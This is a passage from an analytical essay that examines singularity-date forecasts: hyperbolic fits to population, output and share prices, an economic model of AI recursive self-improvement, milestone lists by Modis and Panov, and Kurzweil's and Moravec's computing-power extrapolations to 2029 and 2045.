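| Dow Jones share index | Power law | 2068 |
| Dow Jones share index | Power law with shifting oscillations | 2053 |
| Standard & Poor's share index | Power law | 2067 |
| World output | Power law, with t* chosen beforehand | 2040, 2050 or 2060 |

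For world output, the two physicists tried three dates rather than estimating one, and found that all three described the data satisfactorily. They also plotted the logarithm of the logarithm of output, a scale so compressed that it is hard to distinguish one decade from another.

The agreement between population and share prices depends on the added oscillations. Without them, the dates are 2078 for population and about 2068 for share prices. With them, the Dow Jones fit has so many adjustable quantities that Johansen and Sornette had to limit the acceptable values and discard most solutions, leaving five. In the best of these, the index reaches 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The actual index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so it would have had to more than double by 2026 to return to the curve.

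Roodman dealt with uncertainty more carefully. In his model, shocks such as plagues and wars affect later years, and the long gaps between ancient data points cause no technical difficulty. He estimated the model's four parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded history most probable. With those values, recorded output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

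When the fitted model starts in 10,000 BCE, its median explosion date is 1527. Of the first twenty simulated histories that Roodman plotted, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. So the twelve thousand years of data establish that growth accelerates, but the forecast date depends heavily on the present size of the economy.

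Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

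His smooth line towards 2047 passes $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, so the annual growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left. That is 6.4% for 2019 and 8.5% for 2026, while the world economy has recently been growing at around 3%. The random version allows for a slow decade, but Davidson points out that it still gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043.

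### Ancient data and separate phases

Nobody recorded world output in antiquity. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is 4 million people multiplied by $400, Maddison's estimate of a subsistence income in 1990 dollars. The older series that Johansen and Sornette used comes from DeLong (1998), who also relied on Maddison, but whose data from him on world output per person went back only to 1820. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong estimated the earlier values by extending into the past a linear relationship between output per person and population growth from about 1850 to 1950. This method assumes that slow population growth meant low income, so the ancient part of the output curve is largely derived from the population curve.

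The ancient population figures are themselves too uncertain to settle whether growth sped up smoothly or in jumps.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth accelerated in jumps. His paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes economic history as three phases of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Within a phase the doubling time is constant, so output never becomes infinite at a finite date. On a chart covering many millennia, however, a few such jumps look much like a hyperbola. Hanson plotted output against the time remaining until 2050 and, as Johansen and Sornette report, got a reasonably straight line with wiggles at the transitions.

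The errors in Roodman's model fit Hanson's description fairly well, since separate phases would produce a jump in the 1800s followed by steady growth. Hanson's scheme allows for an even more drastic future. If a fourth phase sped up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output would double within days. He considers such a phase possible within the next century, but two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting when a third would occur.

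The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in recent data instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he reasoned that computing could drive explosive growth only if it readily replaces other inputs. In that case, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of his tests were negative, notably the one for productivity. Some shares were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away. His data show that computers had not caused an acceleration by then, but they predate today's AI systems and provide little evidence about the effects of machines that do research.

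### Could AI restart the loop?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in his essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that wealth used to produce more researchers by feeding more people, and that this stopped when richer parents began to have fewer children. He argues that AI could restore the link, because money could buy computers that do research. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) introduces the essay as "very speculative". Alexander credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

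Jones's equation shows what the argument requires. Suppose machines do the research, society spends a constant share of output on them, and a fixed number of people make all the goods. Output is then proportional to technology A, and so is the number of machine researchers. Replacing p with a multiple of A gives

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^φ

Growth accelerates only if φ is above zero, and Kremer's value of 2/5 would be enough. But Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the United States needs ever more researchers to sustain its growth. Their estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of about −2. With that value, growth would keep slowing even as the number of researchers rose with output.

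If machines can also make the goods, growth can accelerate even when new ideas are hard to find. Each machine then adds output that can be invested in more machines, and each improvement in technology speeds up this process. The stronger form of Alexander's claim therefore depends on automating chip factories, power stations and construction along with research. Any essential task that only people can do would limit growth.

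This calculation counts machine researchers but ignores improvements in their quality. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include those improvements. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an AI system of given ability, more capable systems help find better algorithms, and so on. They ask whether this loop could accelerate without any growth in human researchers or training hardware. It can if the following product exceeds 1, where each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

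(algorithms' response to research effort) × (research effort's response to AI capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

The response of algorithms includes the effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. Cunningham and his co-authors set this response to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The loop sustains its own acceleration if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

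For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Over the 16 ECI points gained since February 2025, a fourfold increase comes to 9% per point, though the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but they think the effect is getting stronger.

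The gap between 9% and 15% makes the verdict look more secure than it is. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI coding help had no proven benefit, so the most recent point may have been worth more. The 15% threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The same paper cites another estimate of that rate, a tenfold improvement each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if the other values stayed the same, so 9% would be enough. An improvement of 2.5 times a year would raise it to 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the assumed tripling. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew faster but produced the same progress, the return would be lower.

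Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the elasticities can fall again. AI might improve some parts of the training process but not others. If the total computation is the sum of what two necessary parts use, cutting one part's use to almost nothing leaves the other's unchanged, and progress stalls after what the paper calls a growth spurt. Researchers may also run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

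The requirements for accelerating world output are even stricter. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that raise production, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Their full model adds a feedback loop closer to Kremer's, in which AI raises output or company revenue, and the money pays for more chips and data, which improve AI. They leave estimating the loop's strength to later work, for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to act more slowly. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

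A restart of the feedback loop would not make 2047 a better forecast. Roodman's curve extrapolates the pace of growth under the old loop, in which a new researcher took about twenty years to grow up. The pace of growth under a new loop would depend on chips, electricity and algorithms, none of which appears in his data.

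## Milestones of evolution and history fitted to a curve

Estimates of population and output go back no further than the earliest humans. To follow acceleration through the whole history of life, some researchers instead use the dates of turning points, such as the first cells, the first mammals, agriculture and the steam engine. These events can't be measured in a common unit, but each has a date, and the gaps between the dates get shorter towards the present. If the gaps keep shrinking by a constant factor, they add up to a finite time, like the doubling times of the hyperbolic town, and the dates converge on a single year, the singularity date t*.

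### Two lists of milestones

Theodore Modis, working in Geneva, published his list in 2002 and 2003. It starts with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil dropped when he plotted the other 27 events as "canonical milestones". In Moscow, Alexander Panov drew up 20 "biospheric revolutions" from a different set of books. Korotayev reprints both lists. The table sorts the events by how many years before 2000 they happened, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range. Each row covers a period about ten times as long as the row below it.

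| Years before 2000 | Modis's milestones | Panov's revolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion | Milky Way (10 billion); life and the Earth (4 billion); complex cells and sex (2 billion) | Origin of life (4 billion); oxygen crisis (1.5 billion) |
| Over 100 million | Multicellular life (1 billion); Cambrian explosion, first trees, first reptiles (430 million); first mammals and dinosaurs (210 million); flowering plants (139 million) | Cambrian explosion (550 million); rise of reptiles (235 million) |
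| Over 10 million | First primates, end of the dinosaurs (54.6 million); first hominids (28.5 million); first orangutan (16.5 million) | End of the dinosaurs, rise of mammals (66 million); spread of apes (22.5 million) |
| Over 1 million | Split between chimpanzees and humans (5.1 million); stone tools (2.2 million) | First hominids (4.4 million); stone tools (1.8 million) |
| Over 100,000 | *Homo sapiens* (555,000); domestication of fire (325,000); human DNA types diverge (200,000); modern humans, burials (105,700) | Fire, *Homo erectus* (650,000); standardised stone tools (400,000); Neanderthal culture (125,000) |
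| Over 10,000 | Rock art (35,800); techniques for starting fire (19,200); agriculture (11,000) | Art and advanced hunting tools (40,000); agriculture (10,500) |
| Over 1,000 | Wheel, writing (4,907); democracy, Buddha (2,437); decimals, fall of Rome (1,440) | Cities and states (5,500); empires, Socrates, Buddha (2,650); start of the Middle Ages (1,485) |
| Over 100 | Renaissance, printing (539); steam engine, political revolutions (225) | Printing, manufacture (500); steam, electricity, telegraph (165) |
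| Over 10 | Radio, cars, aircraft (100); structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy (50) | Information economy (50) |
| 10 or fewer | Internet, human genome (5) | End of the communist bloc, global information networks (9) |

The lists agree on the date of the origin of life, but they differ widely for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. Panov dates the use of fire to twice as long ago as Modis does, and their dates for the end of the dinosaurs differ by 11 million years. Many of Modis's entries also combine several events. The one for 430 million years ago includes the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, which are more than 200 million years apart.

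Korotayev says he has "lots of complaints" about how both men selected, described and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how well a simple curve fitted them.

### From gaps to a rate

Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next one. Panov turned this into a rate by dividing 1 by the gap in years. In Modis's list, for example, the steam engine dates from 1775 and the next milestone, modern physics with radio and cars, from 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. The last milestone has no successor yet, so 27 milestones give 26 rates.

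Korotayev used this rate, y, and looked for the curve of the form

y = C / (t* − t)^β

that comes closest to all the points. For Modis's list the best values were C = 2.054, β = 1.003 and t* = 2029. Since β is practically 1, he simplified the equation to

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

For 1775 the curve gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081, almost exactly the rate in the list. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that it accounts for, is 0.9989, where 1 is a perfect fit. For Panov's list Korotayev found C = 1.886, β = 1.01, t* = 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. In Korotayev's slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), the best exponential curve for Modis's list has an R² of only 0.28.

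With the constant rounded to 2, the equation implies that two hundred years before t*, milestones arrive about once a century. Two thousand years before t*, they arrive about once in a thousand years, and two billion years before it, about once in a billion years.

### Panov's rule and its dates

Panov's own calculation does not use rates. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, numbers the revolutions from 0 and assumes that each gap is shorter than the last by the same factor α:

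t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

Here t_n is the date of revolution number n, and T is the time from the origin of life to t*. On a logarithmic scale, the time left until t* should fall by the same amount with every revolution, so the points should form a straight line. Panov found that they nearly do, with α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15.

The rule makes it easy to see where a date comes from. If the last gap on the list was G years, the future gaps should be G/2.67, then G/2.67², and so on. Together they last G/(2.67 − 1) years, so

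t* = last event + last gap/1.67

Panov's English list ends with the steam revolution in 1830 and the information revolution in 1950, 120 years apart. Dividing 120 by 1.67 gives 72, and adding that to 1950 puts t* in 2022. Turchin's update of the list ends with events in 1991 and 2012, and the same calculation gives 2024.6.

If the rule describes a law of history, it should give roughly the same date when the list of events stops earlier. The next table applies it to successive pairs of events, using the midpoints of Panov's date ranges, which moves the steam revolution to 1835. The resulting dates are calculated from Panov's value of α, and he did not publish them himself.

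| Last two events on the list | Gap in years | t* |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture (8500 BCE) and cities (3500 BCE) | 5,000 | About 500 BCE |
| Cities (3500 BCE) and empires (650 BCE) | 2,850 | About 1060 |
| Empires (650 BCE) and the Middle Ages (515) | 1,164 | About 1210 |
| The Middle Ages (515) and printing (1500) | 985 | 2090 |
| Printing (1500) and steam (1835) | 335 | 2036 |
| Steam (1835) and the information economy (1950) | 115 | 2019 |
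| The information economy (1950) and the end of the communist bloc (1991) | 41 | 2016 |

The first three dates passed, and more revolutions followed. The last few dates look much more stable, mainly because the gaps between events are short. Under the rule, the time from the last event to t* is always about 0.6 times the last gap. Regardless of what happened in the Palaeozoic, a list that ends a few decades before its author's time will therefore produce a t* within a few decades of that time.

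Small changes in the inputs also have a large effect on t*. Panov says that each date on his list can safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present. This may be true for estimating α, which reflects all the gaps, but not for t*. For the information revolution, 30% is about 16 years either way, so with the steam revolution kept at 1830, t* can fall anywhere from 1996 to 2047. The value of α is also uncertain. Panov mentions that the Australian scholar Graeme Snooks had proposed 3, and Kapitza 2.5 to 3. With the events of 1830 and 1950, these values put t* between 2010 and 2030.

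Panov got his published date of 2004 by fitting a line to the whole list, so it depends less on the last two events, but it does depend on how far back the list goes. In Korotayev's slides, the same formula gives 2064 when the list covers only human history, starting in the Middle Palaeolithic. Including events from millions or billions of years ago therefore makes the date 60 years earlier. *Criticism of the justification of history acceleration with the help of synergetics* (Trubitsyn, 2023) quotes a Russian paper, also from 2005, in which Panov expected the limit between 2000 and 2030.

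Schmidhuber's date of about 2040 follows from the same kind of rule with a factor of 2. He counted backwards from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. One lifetime before 2040 is 1960, two is 1880 and four is 1720, when early steam engines were paving the way for the industrial revolution. Sixty-four lifetimes reach back to the invention of writing and 128 to agriculture. With a factor of 2, the time remaining after the last event equals the gap before it, so the 80 years from 1880 to 1960 are followed by another 80, ending in 2040. Applying Schmidhuber's factor to Panov's events of 1830 and 1950 moves t* to 2070.

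### How much a close fit proves

An R² of 0.999 is a remarkable result for the general shape of the curve, but it is little evidence that the date is precise. The rates in Modis's list range from less than one milestone in a billion years to one in 45 years. Korotayev fits them on a logarithmic scale spanning eight powers of ten, where an error of 50% barely affects the R². For example, the simplified equation gives a gap of about 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, but the gap in the list is 1.6 million.

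Only the last few milestones are close enough to the present for a change of t* by a few decades to matter. Refitting the 26 rates with other dates shows how weakly they constrain it:

| t* | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2010 | 0.9988 |
| 2029 (Korotayev's best fit) | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 |

Korotayev did not publish this comparison, but anyone can repeat it with Modis's dates. The year 2029 gives the best fit, 2050 is almost as good, and even 2100 lowers the R² by only 0.0005. The two-year difference between the fits to the two lists is therefore far smaller than the uncertainty of either date. Korotayev also warns against making too much of the close agreement with von Foerster's date, which he attributes to "a very high degree of coincidence".

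The exponent of almost exactly 1 impressed Korotayev more than the date, but it has a simple explanation. Suppose that someone picks events so that each lies closer to t* than the one before by a constant factor r. If an event happened x years before t*, the next one happened x/r years before it. The gap between them is x(1 − 1/r), and the rate is

y = [r/(r − 1)] / x

This is Korotayev's equation with an exponent and an R² of exactly 1. Both values follow from the even spacing on a logarithmic scale, whatever the events or the value of r. If r is 2, the constant r/(r − 1) is also 2, close to the 2.054 in the fit to Modis's list. Each of his milestones therefore lies about half as far from 2029 as the one before.

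The first table in this section shows the even spacing. Modis lists two to four milestones in every row except the last, and Panov lists one to three. Modis lists as many milestones between ten million and a hundred million years ago as between one thousand and ten thousand years ago.

Even 27 dates scattered at random over a logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of about 0.97 in the same calculation. The real lists have a higher R² because their spacing is unusually regular. In Modis's list, every gap takes up between a third and three-quarters of the time then left until 2029. This regularity could reflect a law of evolution, but it could also come from the way people compile such lists. They merge events that seem close together, and events in the remote past can seem close even when they are a hundred million years apart.

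Panov writes that there is no exact method for selecting biospheric revolutions, and he offers his list as a hypothesis. He calls his formula a description rather than a theory and says it cannot support serious predictions about the far future. According to Trubitsyn, Panov admits in his Russian paper that nobody can tell the phases of evolution apart without relying on expert opinion. Trubitsyn thinks Panov still underestimates the difficulty. He argues that the boundaries of historical periods are conventions, based on real features of the past but not drawn with the rigour of natural science.

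Trubitsyn makes the same objection to Kapitza, who divided human history into eleven periods of decreasing length. According to Kapitza, about nine or ten billion people lived in each period, so the periods shortened as the population grew. But the early population figures come mostly from calculation, and Trubitsyn finds the choice of periods largely arbitrary. Kapitza's history starts with *Homo habilis*, for example, and *Homo sapiens* does not appear until the third period. Trubitsyn suspects that Kapitza adjusted the periods to fit the population model, which would explain why they match it so well.

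Panov's rule has failed one test outside the data he used. The rule predicts that the gap before the origin of life was 2.67 times as long as the 2.5 billion years after it, or 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line gives 5.5 billion. Chemistry would have gradually produced life during this gap, but less than 0.2 billion years were available for that on the young Earth. Panov's hypothesis is that the chemical stage took place on older planets and that life, or its ingredients, reached the Earth through space. This may be true, but Trubitsyn regards it as adjusting the facts to fit an elegant theory. Without independent evidence that life came from elsewhere, the simpler conclusion is that the rule does not hold before the first event on the list.

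### Does memory create the acceleration?

Schmidhuber's suspicion that people simply remember recent decades in more detail can be stated more formally using the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. A person who notices an extra 100 grams on a one-kilogram load will not notice it on a fifty-kilogram load. If people judge the past in a similar way, a span of ten years that seems important in recent history would seem insignificant in the Bronze Age. The events that seem most important would then be spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and by the calculation above, a list of them would produce a hyperbola ending near the compiler's own time.

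Korotayev responds to this objection in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020). He concedes that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but maintains that the pattern in the two lists is due mainly to a real hyperbolic acceleration of evolution.

The best evidence for this reply is world population, because nobody selects population figures by how important they seem. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, connects population to the milestones with an argument from Alexey Fomin, who calculated that world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between each revolution on Panov's list and the next. In hyperbolic growth, population grows by that factor when the time left until t* shrinks by the same factor. Each period between revolutions must then be 2.8 times shorter than the one before, which is close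 to Panov's factor of 2.67. Korotayev concludes that population and the rate of revolutions follow the same law because both are aspects of one process, the feedback loop between people and inventions that Kremer modelled.

This argument gives his case limited support for the human part of the list, because world population followed a single hyperbola only from about 1700 to the 1960s. Panov's first six revolutions, from the origin of life to the spread of apes, happened before humans existed, so population figures cannot confirm roughly the first third of his line on the logarithmic scale.

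Lists from different periods would offer a better test. If the acceleration is real, lists from 1900 and 2000 should lead to the same t*. If it comes from memory, each list should lead to a date near its author's lifetime. Cutting off a modern list at 1500 cannot replace this test, because a modern author also chose the earlier events. Henry Adams's two dates from 1909 are the only old example here, and they are inconclusive because 1921 was close to his own time and 2025 was not.

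Some of the acceleration must be real. According to Panov, single-celled life went on for two billion years or more without any great shocks, and memory bias could not have hidden a long series of changes as large as the rise of animals or the spread of agriculture. But a general acceleration is much easier to establish than a constant factor of 2.67. Sergey Tsirel, another Russian researcher whose work Trubitsyn discusses, accepts that biological and social evolution have tended to accelerate, but says that periods of rapid change alternated with slowdowns and stagnation, and that each civilisation had its own rhythm before modern times. He thinks geological evolution has been slowing down and does not belong on the same curve.

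### A vertical climb or an inflection

People who accept the hyperbola disagree about what it predicts. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that it leads to a "polyfurcation" around mid-century, a point where civilisation could take several different directions. Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity*, explains that Nazaretyan's singularity can mean either a social catastrophe or society's transition to a new and unknown state.

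Korotayev instead expects a slowdown, as happened with population growth. Taken literally, his equation for Panov's list gives almost two revolutions a year by 2026, each comparable to agriculture or printing, and he sees no reason to expect anything close to that pace. He interprets t* as a sign of an inflection point, where growth on an S-shaped curve is fastest. He dates this point to 1973 for world population and world output, and he thinks evolution as a whole has also begun to slow.

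Modis, whose list Kurzweil used to argue for ever faster change, expects a slowdown, as Korotayev does. He believes that complexity grows along an S-shaped curve and that its growth was fastest around 2000, so milestones of equal importance should arrive further and further apart after that. The early part of an S-shaped curve resembles the accelerating curves that Kurzweil and Nazaretyan extend upwards, so past milestones alone can support either forecast. Panov also studied a slowdown in science and technology soon after calculating his date.

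David LePoire, who edited a book on the subject with Korotayev, attributes a slowdown to more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the need to spend more on looking after the environment. He still expects change to continue. Only half of the discoveries have been made at the inflection point of an S-shaped learning curve, and he expects three more major phases to follow life, humanity and civilisation. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* suggests that slower change could give people time to make decisions properly. Its example of a rushed decision is just-in-time supply, which businesses adopted before anyone had tested it against a long crisis, and which broke down in the COVID pandemic.

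The milestone lists show no clear slowdown. The equation for Modis's list predicts a gap of 38 years after the milestone of 1950, and the actual gap is 45. The corresponding gap in Panov's list is 41 years, about what his equation predicts. The case for an inflection therefore depends on population, economic growth and studies of innovation. The case would be very strong if Fomin's link between population and revolutions still held. World population was about 5.4 billion in 1991, the date of the last event on Panov's list, and the next revolution would come only when population reached 2.67 times that number, or 14.4 billion. The UN's projection peaks at 10.3 billion, so the next revolution would never come. More likely, the link no longer holds, because invention depends less closely on population growth than it once did.

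Extending the lists past 2000 would not easily settle the question. After Modis's last milestone, in 1995, the equation predicts new ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could suggest the breakthrough in neural networks for 2012 and the pandemic or large language models for 2020. A sceptic could reply that none of these ranks with the invention of writing. Both would be judging by their own sense of what matters, the source of bias that the Weber–Fechner objection describes.

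In 2025 Korotayev published two works that seem to conflict. His reissue of the 2018 analysis keeps the two dates and the forecast of a long slowdown. But Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in an article for the journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences, put the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 at "close to one" and expect an era of technological singularity that will change how humanity evolves. The two positions are compatible if the new era brings a different kind of change at a slower overall pace. If human-level AI arrives in 2028 and is the first milestone since the internet, the gap between them would be 33 years. Korotayev's equation gives 17 years, so AI arriving when forecast would still be evidence against the hyperbola.

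## Computing power extrapolated to the human brain

Kurzweil based his dates, 2029 and 2045, on the falling price of computation, not on the milestones he plotted to argue that history is speeding up. He used a method that the roboticist Hans Moravec developed in the 1970s and 1980s. A forecaster estimates how many calculations per second a computer needs to match a human brain, measures how fast the number of calculations per dollar is growing, and works out when a machine that powerful will become affordable.

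Suppose that a fixed sum of money buys P₀ calculations per second in year t₀, that this number doubles every d years, and that matching the brain takes B calculations per second. The crossing year is then

t = t₀ + d × log₂(B/P₀)

where the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The forecaster has to choose both B and the sum of money, and other choices give other years.

### Moravec's retina and Vinge's thirty years

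In the early 1970s, Moravec tried to make a computer see in three dimensions and found it hopelessly slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field only needed some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought the machines were a million times too weak. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls how his forecast changed over the next 25 years.

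| When made | Brain's operations per second | Assumed machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date moved by more than forty years, largely because Moravec stopped expecting anyone to pay for an Apollo-sized AI project. Between the last two rows, he raised the required computation tenfold and cut the budget to a tenth, which made the target a hundred times harder. The date hardly changed because new data showed prices falling faster than before.

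His later brain estimates are based on the retina, whose function scientists know unusually well. In the third chapter of his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec calculated that it processes about ten images of a million points each second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so imitating the retina takes

10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

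The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got a tenth of that. Either way, he had to assume that a given amount of tissue does about as much computation in the rest of the brain as in the retina. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, slightly earlier than the date he later recalled.

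In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 "largely" on the steady progress of hardware, for which he cited Moravec's book *Mind Children*. He also described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost identical, so his forecast is not independent support for Moravec's.

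One dissenting group at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 1.5 years, the smaller gap closes in 2007 and the larger one in 2042. If the second group was right, Vinge expected chip design to become too complex for people to manage without intelligent machines, so hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s and the singularity might never come. In 2010 he judged that the hardware was still on Moravec's schedule.

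### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explained why computing improves with his law of accelerating returns, which holds that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so it keeps getting faster. He presented the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. His main evidence was the price of computing. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that computing speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

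The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the law into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers help people add to that knowledge, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets the resources spent on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, at a rate c₄. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, so its percentage growth rate rises exponentially too, and the solution has the form

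W = W₀ · exp(k·e^(c₄t))

where k is a constant. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. Its doubling times keep shrinking, as they do on a hyperbola, but they never reach zero, and W is finite in every year.

The appendix also considers dW/dt = W², which is von Foerster's population equation without its constant. Kurzweil notes that W would become infinite at a finite date. He rejects the equation because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He therefore agrees with Korotayev that his own curve has no t*.

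The growth in computing power per dollar is more certain than its acceleration. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil's newer data show a 20-quadrillion-fold increase in 80 years, which is 54 doublings, or one every 1.5 years on average. Doubling every year from 1966 to 2024 would have produced a larger increase in those 58 years alone.

### How Kurzweil gets 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that $1,000 would buy this much computing power in about twenty years.

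In 2005 Kurzweil based his estimate on brain regions that researchers had already simulated in software. Besides Moravec's work on the retina, he used a program by Lloyd Watts, an engineer who modelled human hearing. Locating sounds as well as people do takes about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and the brain uses at least 0.1% of its neurons for this task, so the whole brain comes to about 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil took the similarity of these results as confirmation and then chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

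The similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than Kurzweil thought. All three extrapolate from a region with a comparatively simple task, assuming that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per neuron. If memory or reasoning needs much more, all three are too low. Kurzweil allowed for 10¹⁹ if a simulation had to reproduce the detailed behaviour of every neuron, which he thought necessary only for copying a particular person.

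In 2005, $1,000 bought a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and Ray Kurzweil's price chart projected that it would buy 10¹⁶ in 2025. He moved that date forward to "around 2020" because chips built for a single task can be a thousand times more efficient, and because most of the computing capacity on the Internet was idle. A similar estimate for memory gave 2018. He then added about a decade for the software, which put human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. He proposed to measure this with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and must tell which is which, and he bet that a computer would pass it by 2029.

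Prices therefore account for about fifteen of the 24 years between 2005 and 2029, and the rest is an allowance for software. Kurzweil justified the allowance with the progress of neuroscience. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of his argument, cites his claims that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. It objects that he never compared the pace of software with that of hardware or measured software progress in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. The target has also become much more demanding, since the later version quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) requires AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, not just hold a convincing conversation.

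### How he gets 2045

For the singularity Kurzweil compares machines with humanity as a whole. He rounds the population to 10 billion, so all human brains together perform 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second. On the machine side he expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion machines at $1,000 each. In the early 2030s each of these would perform at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the year's production would total

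10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶

The machines built in a single year would thus equal all human brains. Kurzweil did not think this would be disruptive enough to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would be

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵

or a billion times the human total. The billion is simply the number of machines, since each one now equals humanity.

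The multiplication is correct, but the prices do not match Kurzweil's own formula. In the appendix he fitted this curve to twentieth-century computers, where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Under the formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049, four years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. For 2045 the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly one-fortieth of the figure required for the calculation in the main text. In the main text, S grows from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fifteen years, but under the formula this takes 23 years. In another passage of the same chapter, $1,000 of computing overtakes all human brains by 2050, which is consistent with the formula.

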